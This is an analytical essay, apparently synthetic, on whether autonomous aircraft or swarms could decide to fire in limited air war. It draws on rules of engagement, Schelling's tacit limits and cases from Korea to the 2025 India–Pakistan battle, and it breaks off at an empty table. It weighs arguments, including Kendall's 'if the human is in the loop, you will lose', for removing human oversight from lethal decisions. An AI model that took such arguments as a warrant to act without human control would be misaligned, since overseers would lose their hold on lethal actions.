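# Whether human judgement can be removed from lethal air combat decisions in limited war

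## Limited war, rules of engagement and the decision to fire

In a limited war, at least one side deliberately restricts its aims, its targets, its weapons or the area in which it fights. Governments usually accept such restrictions because they fear that the fighting will otherwise draw in other states or escalate to more destructive weapons. In the air the restrictions apply to every shot, so a fighter pilot may have an enemy aircraft on radar and within missile range but no permission to fire. Air forces already use software for much of their flying and missile guidance, and some are building uncrewed jets to fight beside crewed ones. Judging whether software could also make the decision to fire requires knowing what that decision consists of and who makes each part of it today.

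### What rules of engagement add to the law

Governments issue their restrictions as rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders on when, where, against whom and on whose authority a military unit may use force. The United States has a permanent set, the Standing Rules of Engagement, whose 2005 version was still current in 2020. Much of it is classified, including the part on air operations, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers, reprints unclassified portions. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a model set that any country can use for training or operations.

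The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and weapons that cause needless suffering. No rule of engagement can permit what the law forbids, but a government may restrict its forces further, as much as it likes. Cole and colleagues list possible restrictions as template rules with blanks to fill in. A drafter can close an area to the force, forbid pilots to come within a stated distance of another state's units, put named kinds of property off limits, bar all interference with neutrals, or even forbid crews to aim weapons in a particular direction. A rule can also be "retained", which means that nobody may use it until a named superior approves, either for a single case or for a stated period, area or mission.

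A case from Iraq shows both legal and political limits on the use of force. Deptula (2024), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, recalls commanding the coalition force that policed a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, a political boundary, in 1998 and 1999. Iraqi units had placed anti-aircraft weapons next to sites that the law of war protects. Using explosive bombs there would have broken the law, so Deptula, then a US Air Force general and now an advocate of autonomous weapons, had his crews drop inert ones.

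Rules of engagement exist partly to prevent escalation. According to the US handbook chapter, their purposes include keeping American actions from forcing a potential opponent to respond in "self-defense" and conveying national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach their superiors. So the practice of deciding in advance for people who will be out of contact is much older than the debate about machines.

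The American and Sanremo texts set different defaults for gaps in the rules. Under the US standing rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the approval. Under the Sanremo text, by Cole and colleagues, a commander has no authority for an action the rules do not address, except in self-defence. People fill such gaps from training and context, but a programmer has to pick a default, and the two defaults would produce opposite results for the same aircraft in a situation that no rule covered.

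### Hostile act, hostile intent and positive identification

An air force can shoot at an aircraft because of what it is or because of what it does. The US standing rules cover the first case with the category of a declared hostile force. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, crews may attack it without waiting for threatening behaviour, unless its members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. In the words of *Rules of Engagement*, "the basis for engagement shifts from conduct to status." Few officials can make that declaration, and a government that wants to contain a war has good reason to keep it narrow, covering perhaps one state's combat aircraft inside one area. Outside those limits, its pilots must decide whether to fire based on an aircraft's conduct.

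The conduct that can justify firing is either a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own side, or against people and property that the government has placed under protection; the US definition adds force that directly impedes the mission. Hostile intent is the threat that such force is imminent, which need not mean immediate. Whoever judges whether force is imminent must weigh all the facts known at the time, and US rules allow that judgement to be made at any level, down to a single crew. A pilot may therefore fire on an aircraft that has shown hostile intent but has not yet done any harm.

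Cole and colleagues split hostile intent into capability and intention. They list behaviour that may reveal it, such as taking up an attack profile, closing to weapon release range, illuminating a target with radar, passing targeting information to others or ignoring warnings, but they insist that no checklist settles the matter. They also suggest ways to test the other side's intentions. A pilot can send a radio query or warning, change course to see whether the other aircraft follows, fire warning shots, or illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar, which guides weapons. This last suggestion is in tension with their list of indicators, because the other pilot has reason to treat the radar beam as evidence of a coming attack.

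Countries also disagree about how far self-defence extends. Under US rules, limits on the mission never reduce a commander's right and duty to defend the unit, though the commander may restrict self-defence by individuals within it. Some other states let higher authorities limit unit self-defence too. Gaston (2017) found that most European states take a narrower view of self-defence, and that in Afghanistan policy or tactical restrictions often kept troops from using the rules on hostile act and hostile intent. Two allied pilots who see the same manoeuvre may therefore have different permissions to fire.

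All of this assumes that the pilot knows whose aircraft it is. Combat identification is the process of establishing whether a detected aircraft is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. Positive identification is reached when the evidence meets the standard that the rules set for firing. The drafter of the rules chooses that standard. On the Sanremo menu, the drafter can require visual identification, which includes the use of binoculars and telescopes, either alone or with other evidence. A looser rule accepts any stated combination from a list that includes electronic replies from the aircraft, thermal images, intercepted signals, data from other units, and the track's origin and behaviour. The drafter can also forbid the use of information from a particular source. A strict visual rule is a serious handicap in modern air combat, because the pilot must fly close enough to look and so loses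 the advantage of a long-range missile.

### One engagement, step by step

Deptula lists the stages of the "kill chain", the military name for the sequence of steps in an attack, as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Under the restrictions of a limited war, the "target" stage needs to be broken down further because it includes identification, intent, rules and authority. The US rules for air operations are secret and air forces divide the work differently, so the following case is an illustration, not any one country's procedure.

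Suppose state A is fighting state B over an island. A's government has declared B's combat aircraft hostile inside a zone around the island. Outside the zone it allows force only in self-defence, and it has barred its pilots from B's own airspace. Identification requires two independent kinds of evidence. The air commander has kept control of the rule on shots beyond visual range (BVR), where the pilot knows the target only through sensors. Two of A's fighters are patrolling near the edge of the zone. A controller in a ground station or radar aircraft directs them and has a much wider picture of the airspace than either pilot.

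One of the fighters detects a contact about a hundred kilometres away, outside the zone. The pilot has chosen where to point the radar and whether to transmit, since a radar beam reveals the aircraft that sends it. The controller decides which fighter, if either, should investigate the contact. The commander decided earlier to place the patrol there rather than fifty kilometres further back.

Next they track the contact long enough to know its course, speed and height. The controller has to determine whether the marks on the ground radar and the fighter's radar are one aircraft or two. The pilot has to be sure that the controller is talking about the same aircraft. The commander decides whether to send more fighters, knowing that B will see them arrive.

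The pilot, the controller and the commander all help identify an aircraft. The pilot sends an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer in code, and studies the onboard sensor data. The controller compares the aircraft's track with civil flight plans and works out where it took off. If the only corroborating evidence comes from an ally's radar, the commander must decide whether to accept it, unless the rules of engagement already settle the question.

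The contact now turns towards the patrol. To judge its intent, the controller calls it on the international distress frequency and asks it to identify itself and state its intentions, but gets no reply. The pilot changes course to see whether it follows. The pilot knows the contact's range, its closing speed and whether its nose stays pointed at the patrol. The controller knows whether other aircraft along the front are doing the same thing. The commander may know something neither of them does, such as that B's pilots have made a run like this every morning for a week and turned back each time.

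The pilot and controller then check the rules. Outside the zone, A's pilots may fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. Once a contact crosses the boundary, they may fire if it is one of B's combat aircraft, whatever its intentions. The pilot checks the aircraft's position and which weapons are allowed. The controller checks the boundary and which rules are in force that day, since they may have changed overnight. The Sanremo procedure requires a commander who finds the rules unclear to seek clarification at once.

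Even when the rules permit a shot, the pilot may not have the authority to take it. Here the commander has kept the authority to approve long-range shots, so the controller passes the request up and the pilot waits. The commander can refuse a shot that every written rule allows, perhaps because ceasefire talks opened an hour ago. If the contact fires first, a pilot under American-style rules can respond in self-defence without waiting for the commander's answer.

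If approval comes, the pilot decides when to fire, which missile to use and how many. The controller makes sure that no friendly aircraft or airliner is near the line of fire. The commander can withdraw permission until the missile is launched. After that, the missile largely guides itself, as with the American AIM-120 and comparable Russian and Chinese missiles.

Someone must also decide when to break off an engagement. Force in self-defence is lawful only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues, and an aircraft that has turned back may no longer show either. A retreating aircraft that belongs to a declared hostile force can still be attacked inside the zone, but the pursuit may have to stop at B's airspace. The pilot judges whether the fight is over, the controller tells the pilot where the boundary is, and the commander can order all aircraft home for other reasons. Cole and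 colleagues end their model targeting checklist with a duty to reassess the attack if circumstances change.

Much of the early work in this sequence is measurement. The later steps depend increasingly on facts from outside the cockpit, some of which are political and only hours old.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot by itself, provided that the operator keeps control of the selection. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised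 autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can step in and stop an engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies the common phrase "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones.

In air combat, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of aircraft does not. If an operator tells an uncrewed jet to attack the four fighters now approaching from the north, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it carries out the order in a sophisticated way. If the operator tells it to attack any fighter of that model that enters a given area, the weapon is autonomous because it selects the targets itself.

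Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous even when they lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how the missile is used as well as on its hardware. The same missile would no longer meet the definition if a crew fired it towards empty sky and left it to find a target.

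Advocates of autonomy often argue that it is nothing new in war. Deptula, for example, points to the thousands of air-to-air missiles that already guide themselves to their targets. But a pilot has ordinarily chosen the target, so these missiles are weak precedents for letting a machine make that choice. His better examples are the Phalanx gun, which has protected ships automatically for decades, and the fully autonomous mode of Israel's Iron Dome. Both defend a ship or a fixed place against incoming threats, which is a much narrower problem than deciding whether an aircraft across a political boundary may be attacked.

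The definition of lethal autonomous weapons is still disputed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had not agreed on one, but Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that a UN group of governmental experts now has. The group's definition covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results while no human operator intervenes. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad, because a system built only to destroy equipment can still kill when the wreckage lands on a town. Their objection applies directly to air combat, where one uncrewed aircraft may shoot down another over people's homes.

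Lundgren and Wood call the American approach the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They contrast it with a "demanding view" that reserves the word autonomous for far more capable machines. Britain's defence ministry once required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could therefore declare that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. By that test, an uncrewed jet hunting alone over the island might not count as autonomous. The American definitions are more useful here because they depend on who or what chooses the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

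### Where human judgement can sit

Human judgement can enter the decision to fire at three different times, and removing it means something different at each.

At the moment of firing, a person considers the particular aircraft, its location and the evidence then available, and approves or refuses the shot. Removing judgement at this point means firing the missile without anyone having considered that target. Supervision is an intermediate arrangement in which the machine fires unless a person objects, so a distracted or overloaded supervisor has the same effect as one who consents.

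At launch, a commander decides to send a given aircraft into a given area for a given time, with stated weapons and permitted targets. This is a human judgement about a kind of situation rather than an individual target aircraft. Superiors already make this kind of judgement when they activate a retained rule for a whole mission or area. The judgement can become outdated during the flight. A commander who approved a mission at dawn, for example, would not know about ceasefire talks that began at nine. If human judgement were removed at launch, aircraft would take off and begin searching for targets to attack on an automatic alert, without anyone having weighed that day's circumstances.

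People first exercise judgement when they write the rules. Officials, officers and lawyers decide what counts as hostile and how much evidence is enough, and for an autonomous aircraft, engineers turn those decisions into software. Deptula argues that humans write the targeting algorithms and can write the law of war into them. Human judgement would be missing from this stage only if no person had set the criteria, for example if a system altered its own threshold for hostile intent while in service. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that learns this way almost certainly could not pass the testing that the law requires before use.

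It is less clear how much of the decision to fire written rules can settle. The US standing rules were meant to give clear, unambiguous guidance, which seems suited to software. But they were also meant to help people deal with unforeseen situations, and they relied on those people's judgement, warning commanders that rules of engagement "can never substitute for their sound judgment". US policy on autonomous weapons also leaves open where judgement must be exercised. According to the Congressional Research Service, the "human judgment" it requires covers how, when, where and why a weapon is used, and does not require manual control.

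The three main positions in the debate differ over which of these moments require a human decision. The first is that a person must decide each engagement with the actual target in view. The second is that the aircraft itself, or a self-coordinating swarm of uncrewed aircraft, should decide, because people are too slow or too fallible for future combat. The third is that people should set the area, time, targets and conditions before launch, and machines should then act freely within those limits.

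## The case that a human must decide each engagement

People who want a human to approve every shot usually argue from law, ethics or distrust of the technology. Limited war supplies another argument, which rests on how enemies keep a war small:

1. Some of the limits in a limited war are tacit. No agreement records them, and they shift with the politics of the war.
2. Applying such a limit to a case that nobody foresaw means understanding what the limit is for.
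3. Present machines follow rules, or patterns learned in training, without that understanding.
4. A single wrong shot can break a limit, and the two sides may not find a new one in time to stop the war from spreading.
5. Therefore a person who understands the limits must decide each engagement.

The premises show that somebody with the right understanding has to be involved, but not that this person must decide each engagement. That person might do the work before take-off, or from a capital without ever seeing a radar screen. Supporting the second claim requires cases in which the understanding mattered at the moment of firing.

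### How enemies agree on limits without talking

The claims about tacit limits and their fragility come from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) began with puzzles in which two people must make matching choices without communicating. In one, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get without a clash. Each must send troops to a line without knowing the other's orders, and they will fight if their lines overlap or leave a wide gap. Schelling tried the puzzle on an informal sample. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the map's only river, while the other fifteen produced fourteen different lines. Because the river was conspicuous and unique, each player could expect the other to pick it, even though it had no special claim to be a fair division.

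Schelling thought that enemies limit wars in much the same way. They can seldom negotiate during the fighting, so each shows by its conduct what it will refrain from doing and watches whether the other does the same. A limit reached this way has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because if it differed only in degree, neither side could tell where it lay. His example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use. "No gas" was a simple limit, but allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which the two sides had no way to settle.

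He returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He wrote that enemies in a limited war bargain over how to fight as well as over the outcome. His main case was the Korean War of 1950–1953. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. Its enemies did not bomb South Korea, attack bases in Japan or, except with shore batteries, fire on American ships. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. The limits held only because each side faced the threat that the other would drop its own restraint.

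Such limits are fragile. Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a government might accept a limited defeat rather than break one, because afterwards "there is no assurance that any new ones can be found" in time. A breach also challenges the other government, which may feel bound to respond even if the damage was slight. *Arms and Influence* gives an example from late 1964, when Syrian artillery, which had often exchanged fire with Israeli outposts, shelled civilians. Israel responded with aircraft, and Schelling had heard that an important reason was to answer one departure from routine with another. A missile that hits the wrong aircraft could provoke the same kind of response, even though no government had decided to break a limit.

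Schelling gives less support to the idea that limits need subtle interpretation. When bargaining is tacit, he wrote, "there is little room for fine print", so proposals have to be simple and rely on conspicuous landmarks. If two hostile governments can both recognise a limit from where the bombs fall, a navigation computer can probably recognise it too. He did insist on continuing human control in one passage, saying that no national leader would turn the dial to "automatic" and let a war run its course while the country still had people to protect. But that passage concerns the political direction of nuclear war, not the release of individual weapons.

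### The airmen's version

In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*, Pietrucha (2015) argues from his 156 combat missions as a US Air Force electronic warfare officer that aircrew can foresee the "strategic consequences" of a tactical act, while a machine cannot look past its next decision tree. He cites a strike over Serbia in April 1999, when two captains in an F-15E launched a bomb with a camera in its nose at coordinates where headquarters had reported a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact they saw a tower, and then recognised a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Pietrucha thinks they would have done the same if the radar had stood beside the church, because the harm from destroying a church would have outweighed the value of destroying the radar.

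The episode shows people weighing a political cost within seconds, but it applies poorly to air combat. The bomb's camera showed the crew a building that any European would recognise. A pilot who fires beyond visual range has a radar track but no picture, and so has less information on which to base a judgement.

Pietrucha's view of the technology is also out of date. He wrote that autonomy in aircraft had advanced little since the Vietnam War. Moscioni (2025) reports in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* that by 2023 software was flying a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. Moscioni, who entered the US Navy as a pilot of the EA-18G electronic warfare jet, still expects people to keep choosing targets, mainly because pilots must be able to trust the aircraft beside them, the software suffers from faults such as delays and invented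 outputs, and handing more of air warfare to machines raises ethical problems. He also cites a design by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a person may set the strategy and select targets and weapons while software handles the manoeuvring.

None of Moscioni's reasons depends on the war being limited. Engineers may fix the faults, and trust may grow with use, but the argument from tacit limits would apply even to an aircraft that never malfunctioned. His report is therefore better evidence of what American planners currently intend than of what they must do. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Shifting Role of Human Pilots in the Future of Air Warfare* is more relevant because it claims that understanding an adversary's intent and anticipating consequences require human judgement, but it offers no test of the claim.

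Frank Kendall, who was civilian secretary of the US Air Force and had earlier worked as a human rights lawyer, was more optimistic about rules in software. He told Breaking Defense (2024) that he thought his service knew how to impose the law of armed conflict on its weapons, and that the harder problem was whom to hold accountable when something went wrong. Even if he is right about the law, which is a public text that changes slowly, programmers cannot encode a tacit limit until somebody notices it and writes it down.

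The premise that machines lack understanding is therefore the least settled of the four. Language models can explain why a government might forbid its pilots to cross a river, and Moscioni lists such models among the tools that developers now use for uncrewed aircraft. Whether the software would reliably act on such an explanation in an unfamiliar case matters more here than whether the explanation amounts to understanding. Neither Pietrucha nor Moscioni cites a test of that reliability.

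### Korea: the Yalu and the hidden pilots

President Truman's government barred American aircraft from crossing the Yalu into Manchuria, the part of China where enemy MiG-15 fighters were based. It wanted to defeat the invasion of South Korea without a confrontation with the Soviet Union, especially in Europe. Many commanders and pilots resented the order. In November 1950 Washington let them bomb the Yalu bridges, but only at the Korean end. It also asked its allies whether fighters might chase enemy aircraft into Manchuria for a few minutes. The allies objected, and Washington dropped the idea.

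Kenneth Werrell's history *Sabres over MiG Alley* (2005) describes American fighter pilots in the Korean War who followed MiGs across the Yalu River into Manchuria despite a ban on crossing, sometimes with their superiors' knowledge. China and the Soviet Union did not widen the war in response.

These flights are a serious objection to the argument. Superiors ordered the restraint against the wishes of many pilots, and it was pilots who broke it. A fixed border is also one of the easiest rules to put into software. An autonomous fighter with an accurate map and reliable navigation would have turned back at the river every time, even with a MiG in front of it.

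The limit also survived the breaches, which counts against the claim that one wrong act can end a tacit bargain. The enemy may have seen a fighter in pursuit as different in kind from a bomber raiding a Chinese airfield, and found the pursuit convenient to ignore. The restraint also survived an outright mistake. On 8 October 1950 two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. Moscow protested, and Washington admitted the error, expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage. The Soviet Union did not retaliate. A wrong shot may therefore break a limit, but governments that want to keep the limit can repair the harm.

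In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Moscow sent its own airmen to fly MiG-15s under Chinese and North Korean markings during the Korean War, and kept them away from places where they could be captured if they bailed out. American intelligence knew about them, partly from Russian speech on the radio. Washington kept the secret too, because publicity would have brought demands for a stronger response. Carson argues that each side helped to hide the fighting so that neither would have to escalate it.

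This was a tacit limit of the kind Schelling described. Keeping it took considerable political understanding, which officials in Washington and Moscow supplied, mostly by deciding what to say in public. An American fighter pilot didn't need that understanding to decide whether to fire, because he could shoot at a MiG whoever was flying it.

Supporters of a human decision can concede that software would have observed the Yalu boundary better than the pilots did, and still argue that a rule that works for years can produce the wrong result in an unusual case. In the island war described earlier, state A may attack any of state B's combat aircraft inside a zone. Suppose one of B's fighters is damaged and drifts into the zone towards the nearest runway while ceasefire talks are under way. The rule permits the shot. But the zone exists to protect the island, the fighter is in no condition to threaten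 it, and shooting the fighter down might end the talks. A sensible commander would let it land. A programmer could add an exception for damaged aircraft, but B could fake damage to exploit it, and the exception would not cover the next unusual case.

The example is invented, and nobody can say how often such cases arise. It also holds only if the person deciding knows about the talks, and a pilot whose radio had failed would have no more information about them than the software.

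### Vietnam: closed airfields and the Chinese border

In Vietnam the limits kept changing. When President Johnson began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, he and his civilian advisers put the enemy's fighter bases off limits, along with a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border. They feared that raids on the bases would push North Vietnam's fighters onto Chinese airfields, and that stray aircraft near the border might bring China into the war. American crews could attack a MiG in the air but not on the runway, and they often had to identify it by eye before firing.

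Johnson allowed attacks on the first of the airfields in April 1967 and on Phuc Yen, one of the most important, that October. A raid on Phuc Yen in February 1968 is one of Pietrucha's main examples of what machines cannot do. Ground fire tore off part of a jet's wing and stopped an engine, leaving the jet too slow to use its cluster bombs properly. The two captains aboard flew on and disabled two parked bombers by jettisoning their weapons and a fuel tank on top of them. Pietrucha doubts that any program would have flown the mission that way. Yet six months earlier the same attack, flown with the same skill and courage, would have violated the president's orders limiting the war.

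Pietrucha adds, as praise, that he never saw an American crew abort a mission because the danger had exceeded the level set in the briefing. Pilots may well treat a limit meant to protect them differently from a political restriction meant to prevent a larger war. Even so, a habit of pressing on is a reason to doubt that someone is suited to a job that includes holding fire.

China sent anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but kept its fighters out of the battles over Hanoi. Chinese fighters did shoot down American aircraft that strayed across the border, but neither government widened the war in response. No one can prove whether the buffer kept China out or China would have stayed out anyway.

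The Vietnam War was also a hard test of Schelling's larger theory. In *Arms and Influence* he described the bombing of North Vietnam as coercive pressure, meant to make the harm of fighting on outweigh what Hanoi could gain by it. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, a bargain in his scheme requires one side to make a final, sufficient concession as a rational choice. Years of bombing did not win the concession Washington wanted from Hanoi. Schelling himself had remarked that nearly everyone thought the first American air strikes, in 1964, were well judged, except possibly the North Vietnamese and the Chinese, whose opinion mattered most. A government can misjudge how its enemy will read a signal even when a human decides each engagement. The narrower observation, that enemies notice borders and respond when they are breached, does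 not depend on whether bombing can persuade an enemy.

Vietnam only partly supports the argument that a human must decide each shot. The limits on the air war had a purpose, and when that purpose changed, people had to notice and revise the rules. But the main revisions came months apart, and headquarters could have loaded a new list of permitted airfields into an aircraft as easily as it briefed a crew. A limit that changed while the aircraft was in the air would be harder to handle.

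### Syria, June 2017

The US-led coalition in Syria was fighting the Islamic State and said it did not seek to fight the Syrian government or its Russian ally, but its rules allowed aircraft to defend partner forces on the ground. On 18 June 2017, troops loyal to the Syrian government attacked one of those partners, the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, south of Tabqa. Coalition aircraft flew low over the attackers to make them stop, and officers called the Russians on a hotline set up to prevent accidents.

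About two hours later a Syrian Su-22 fighter-bomber approached the same area. Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel, a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18E, later said the Americans had warned it by radio and released flares near it. The Su-22 dropped bombs close to the partner forces. Tremel fired a short-range missile, which missed, and then a longer-range one, which destroyed the jet. The coalition called the shot collective self-defence. Syria said its aircraft had been attacking the Islamic State.

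Russia said it would suspend the hotline and track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. Australia briefly halted its flights over Syria. American and Russian aircraft did not fire on each other.

In this case a person was close to the decision and knew a good deal about its setting. A programmer could still write the final step as a rule, because the jet had ignored warnings and dropped bombs near people whom Tremel had authority to defend. It is harder to write a rule for the several minutes before that, when he had an armed aircraft within reach and acted as though a warning might still turn it back. He could have argued before the bombs fell that it had shown hostile intent, but a shot then would have been much harder to justify to Moscow.

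The aftermath also shows that human approval can guarantee little. An experienced pilot gave warnings, followed his rules and fired only after a hostile act, and Russia still threatened the coalition's aircraft. But his actions gave his government an account it could defend in public. It is unknown how far that account influenced Russian decisions.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The battle of 7 May 2025 is a better guide to modern long-range combat, although both governments dispute much of what happened. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India bombed what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It said it had struck no Pakistani military facilities. A large air battle followed, and by most accounts each side's fighters stayed in their own airspace. Pakistani officials cited in an August 2025 Reuters investigation put the range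 of one successful missile shot at about 200 kilometres.

The officers involved disagree about the rules of engagement. Captain Shiv Kumar, India's defence attaché in Indonesia, told a seminar in June that India had lost aircraft because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military installations and air defences. The Indian embassy replied that reports had taken his remarks out of context. In August the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, said that the government had imposed no restrictions and that any constraints had been the military's own. Pakistani officials claimed that their pilots had orders to fire only at aircraft that had released weapons.

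The losses are just as contested. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, and later six. US officials told Reuters on 8 May that a Chinese-built J-10 had shot down at least two, and that at least one of the Indian losses was a French-built Rafale. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, admitted losses at the end of May but rejected the figure of six. Singh later claimed that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

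If Kumar's account is right, the restriction covered a simple category of targets. It was dangerous for the pilots and easy to program. It had ended by 10 May, when India struck Pakistani air bases and a ceasefire took effect. Planners had the days before the strikes to revise their orders, so an autonomous aircraft could have received the new target list before take-off.

The rule that Pakistani officials described would be harder for a machine to follow when it is out of contact. An Indian fighter on its own side of the border would have become a permitted target only once that particular aircraft had released a weapon. A machine could apply this rule by itself if its own sensors detected the release. If only a distant radar detected it, a person or another system would have to pass on the information. And if leaders had decided at that moment not to respond to the attack, the aircraft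 could have learned this only through a working link. The same is true of a human pilot, as it was for the smoking fighter over the island. The argument establishes most firmly that someone who knows the current state of the war should be able to reach an aircraft that is about to fire.

### A human decision without a human in the cockpit

The person who decides need not be on board the aircraft. Pietrucha and Moscioni both defend crewed fighters, but that argument is separate from the question of who should decide, though the two are easily confused. In Pietrucha's own example, the officer who spared the Serbian church made the decision by remote control, watching a video feed from a bomb that had already left his aircraft.

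Air forces are now building this arrangement on a larger scale. In July 2025, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A jets in a training exercise over Florida. Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* describes a possible engagement in which uncrewed jets find a suspicious contact and alert every pilot in the area, and a pilot consults the orders, the rules of engagement or a higher authority before authorising the jets to fire. According to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), designers also hope that uncrewed wingmen could draw enemy fire and extend the reach of the sensors, giving the human pilot extra seconds to decide whether to strike.

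Distance from the fight can improve the decision, since political news may reach a commander on the ground before it reaches any pilot. An officer at a console can answer for an order as well as a pilot can, so the accountability Kendall worries about does not require a human in the cockpit.

Pietrucha's best argument for putting the person on board is that remote control can add a delay of up to three seconds and an enemy can attack the radio link. He wrote that this is why the remotely piloted aircraft of 2015 flew only where they faced almost no opposition. Controlling the aircraft from another jet nearby shortens the delay, but the enemy will still try to jam the signal. A government that requires a human decision for every shot must therefore accept that an uncrewed fighter cut off from its controller will not fire, even while an enemy fires at it.

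## The case for letting aircraft and swarms decide

Some officers and officials think that an uncrewed fighter or a self-coordinating swarm should decide for itself whether to fire, and that air forces should not accept a fighter that holds its fire whenever the enemy cuts its radio link. They argue that human approval takes too long, that jamming will block it, and that a large swarm would need more approvals than people could give. These arguments justify different amounts of delegation.

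### Byrnes, Hammes and Kendall

Michael Byrnes, then a US Air Force captain, made the boldest version of this argument for air combat. In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014) started from the OODA loop, American fighter pilot John Boyd's model, in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and gains an advantage by doing so faster than the opponent. Byrnes treated every step as information processing and expected machines to do each one better, because a computer can make millions of corrections in the 200 to 300 milliseconds a person needs to react to a simple stimulus.

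Byrnes's imaginary aircraft, the FQ-X, is small and hard to detect. It closes to gun range and fires an explosive round into a chosen part of the enemy's engine. Two rounds would cost about $20, against about $300,000 for a short-range missile. Each FQ-X could pass on what it learned in a fight to the others, even if it lost. Byrnes thought that one FQ-X with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could destroy an entire fleet. His forecast relied on stealth materials still at the research stage.

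Byrnes still kept a role for people. He suggested splitting an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and setting a level of autonomy for each. The aircraft could stay silent for most of the fight and contact its operator when a moral question outweighed the tactical risk. Alternatively, it could fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but need an operator's consent to take a human life. In a limited war, the second scheme would let a person decide many of the most sensitive shots, those at crewed aircraft.

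T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, makes the moral case in *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice* (2023), an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He argues that a government that sends its citizens to war owes them the weapons to win, and that refusing autonomy will lead to deaths and perhaps defeat. He rejects the objection that death by machine violates human dignity, because people have often killed out of fatigue, anger or prejudice.

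Hammes also has better precedents than the homing missile. Since 1979 the US Navy has had the Captor mine, which waits on the seabed and launches a torpedo when its sensors detect a designated kind of target. More than ten countries operate the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies to a chosen area and hunts a class of targets by their electromagnetic emissions. Both weapons select their own targets, but only after a person has chosen the place and the kind of target. Hammes describes even simple mines as weapons in which a human "starts the loop". His precedents therefore support setting limits before launch at least as well as they support leaving the whole decision to the machine.

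Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, made the case for speed at a defence conference in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could supervise the software but would lose if they tried to intervene.

By July 2026, when he was out of office, he had added a condition. Military Times reported his view that a machine should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but "you got to be confident of that". He wanted the machine to outperform people even at their best, and noted that it would never be tired or afraid. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the related claim that robots could hold their fire for longer because they do not have to protect themselves.

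The newer claim is about the quality of decisions as well as their speed, so testing it requires a way to measure quality. Kendall's example was a rifle range where targets pop up and the soldier must decide which to shoot. Whoever built the range knows the right answers and can score both the soldier and the machine. Limited war has no such answers to score against, because whether a pilot was right to hold fire may depend on what the enemy's government would have done next, which nobody can observe.

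All three advocates think people can remain responsible for what the machine does. Hammes would hold the commander and the operator who activated the weapon responsible, as with any other weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not an unavoidable result of the technology. Byrnes was less comfortable. He recalled that in 1994, when people made all the decisions, a failure of American airspace control led to two Black Hawk helicopters being shot down and 26 people dying, and nobody went to jail. Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either, but that is a weak reason to make responsibility harder to trace.

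### How much time a pilot has

Kendall's warning is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 265 metres a second each, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at high altitude. The distance between them shrinks by 530 metres a second, so going from 150 km apart to 50 km takes 100,000 ÷ 530 seconds, or just over three minutes. If both fly supersonically, the time falls by about two-fifths.

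| Change in distance | Closing at 530 m/s | Closing at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
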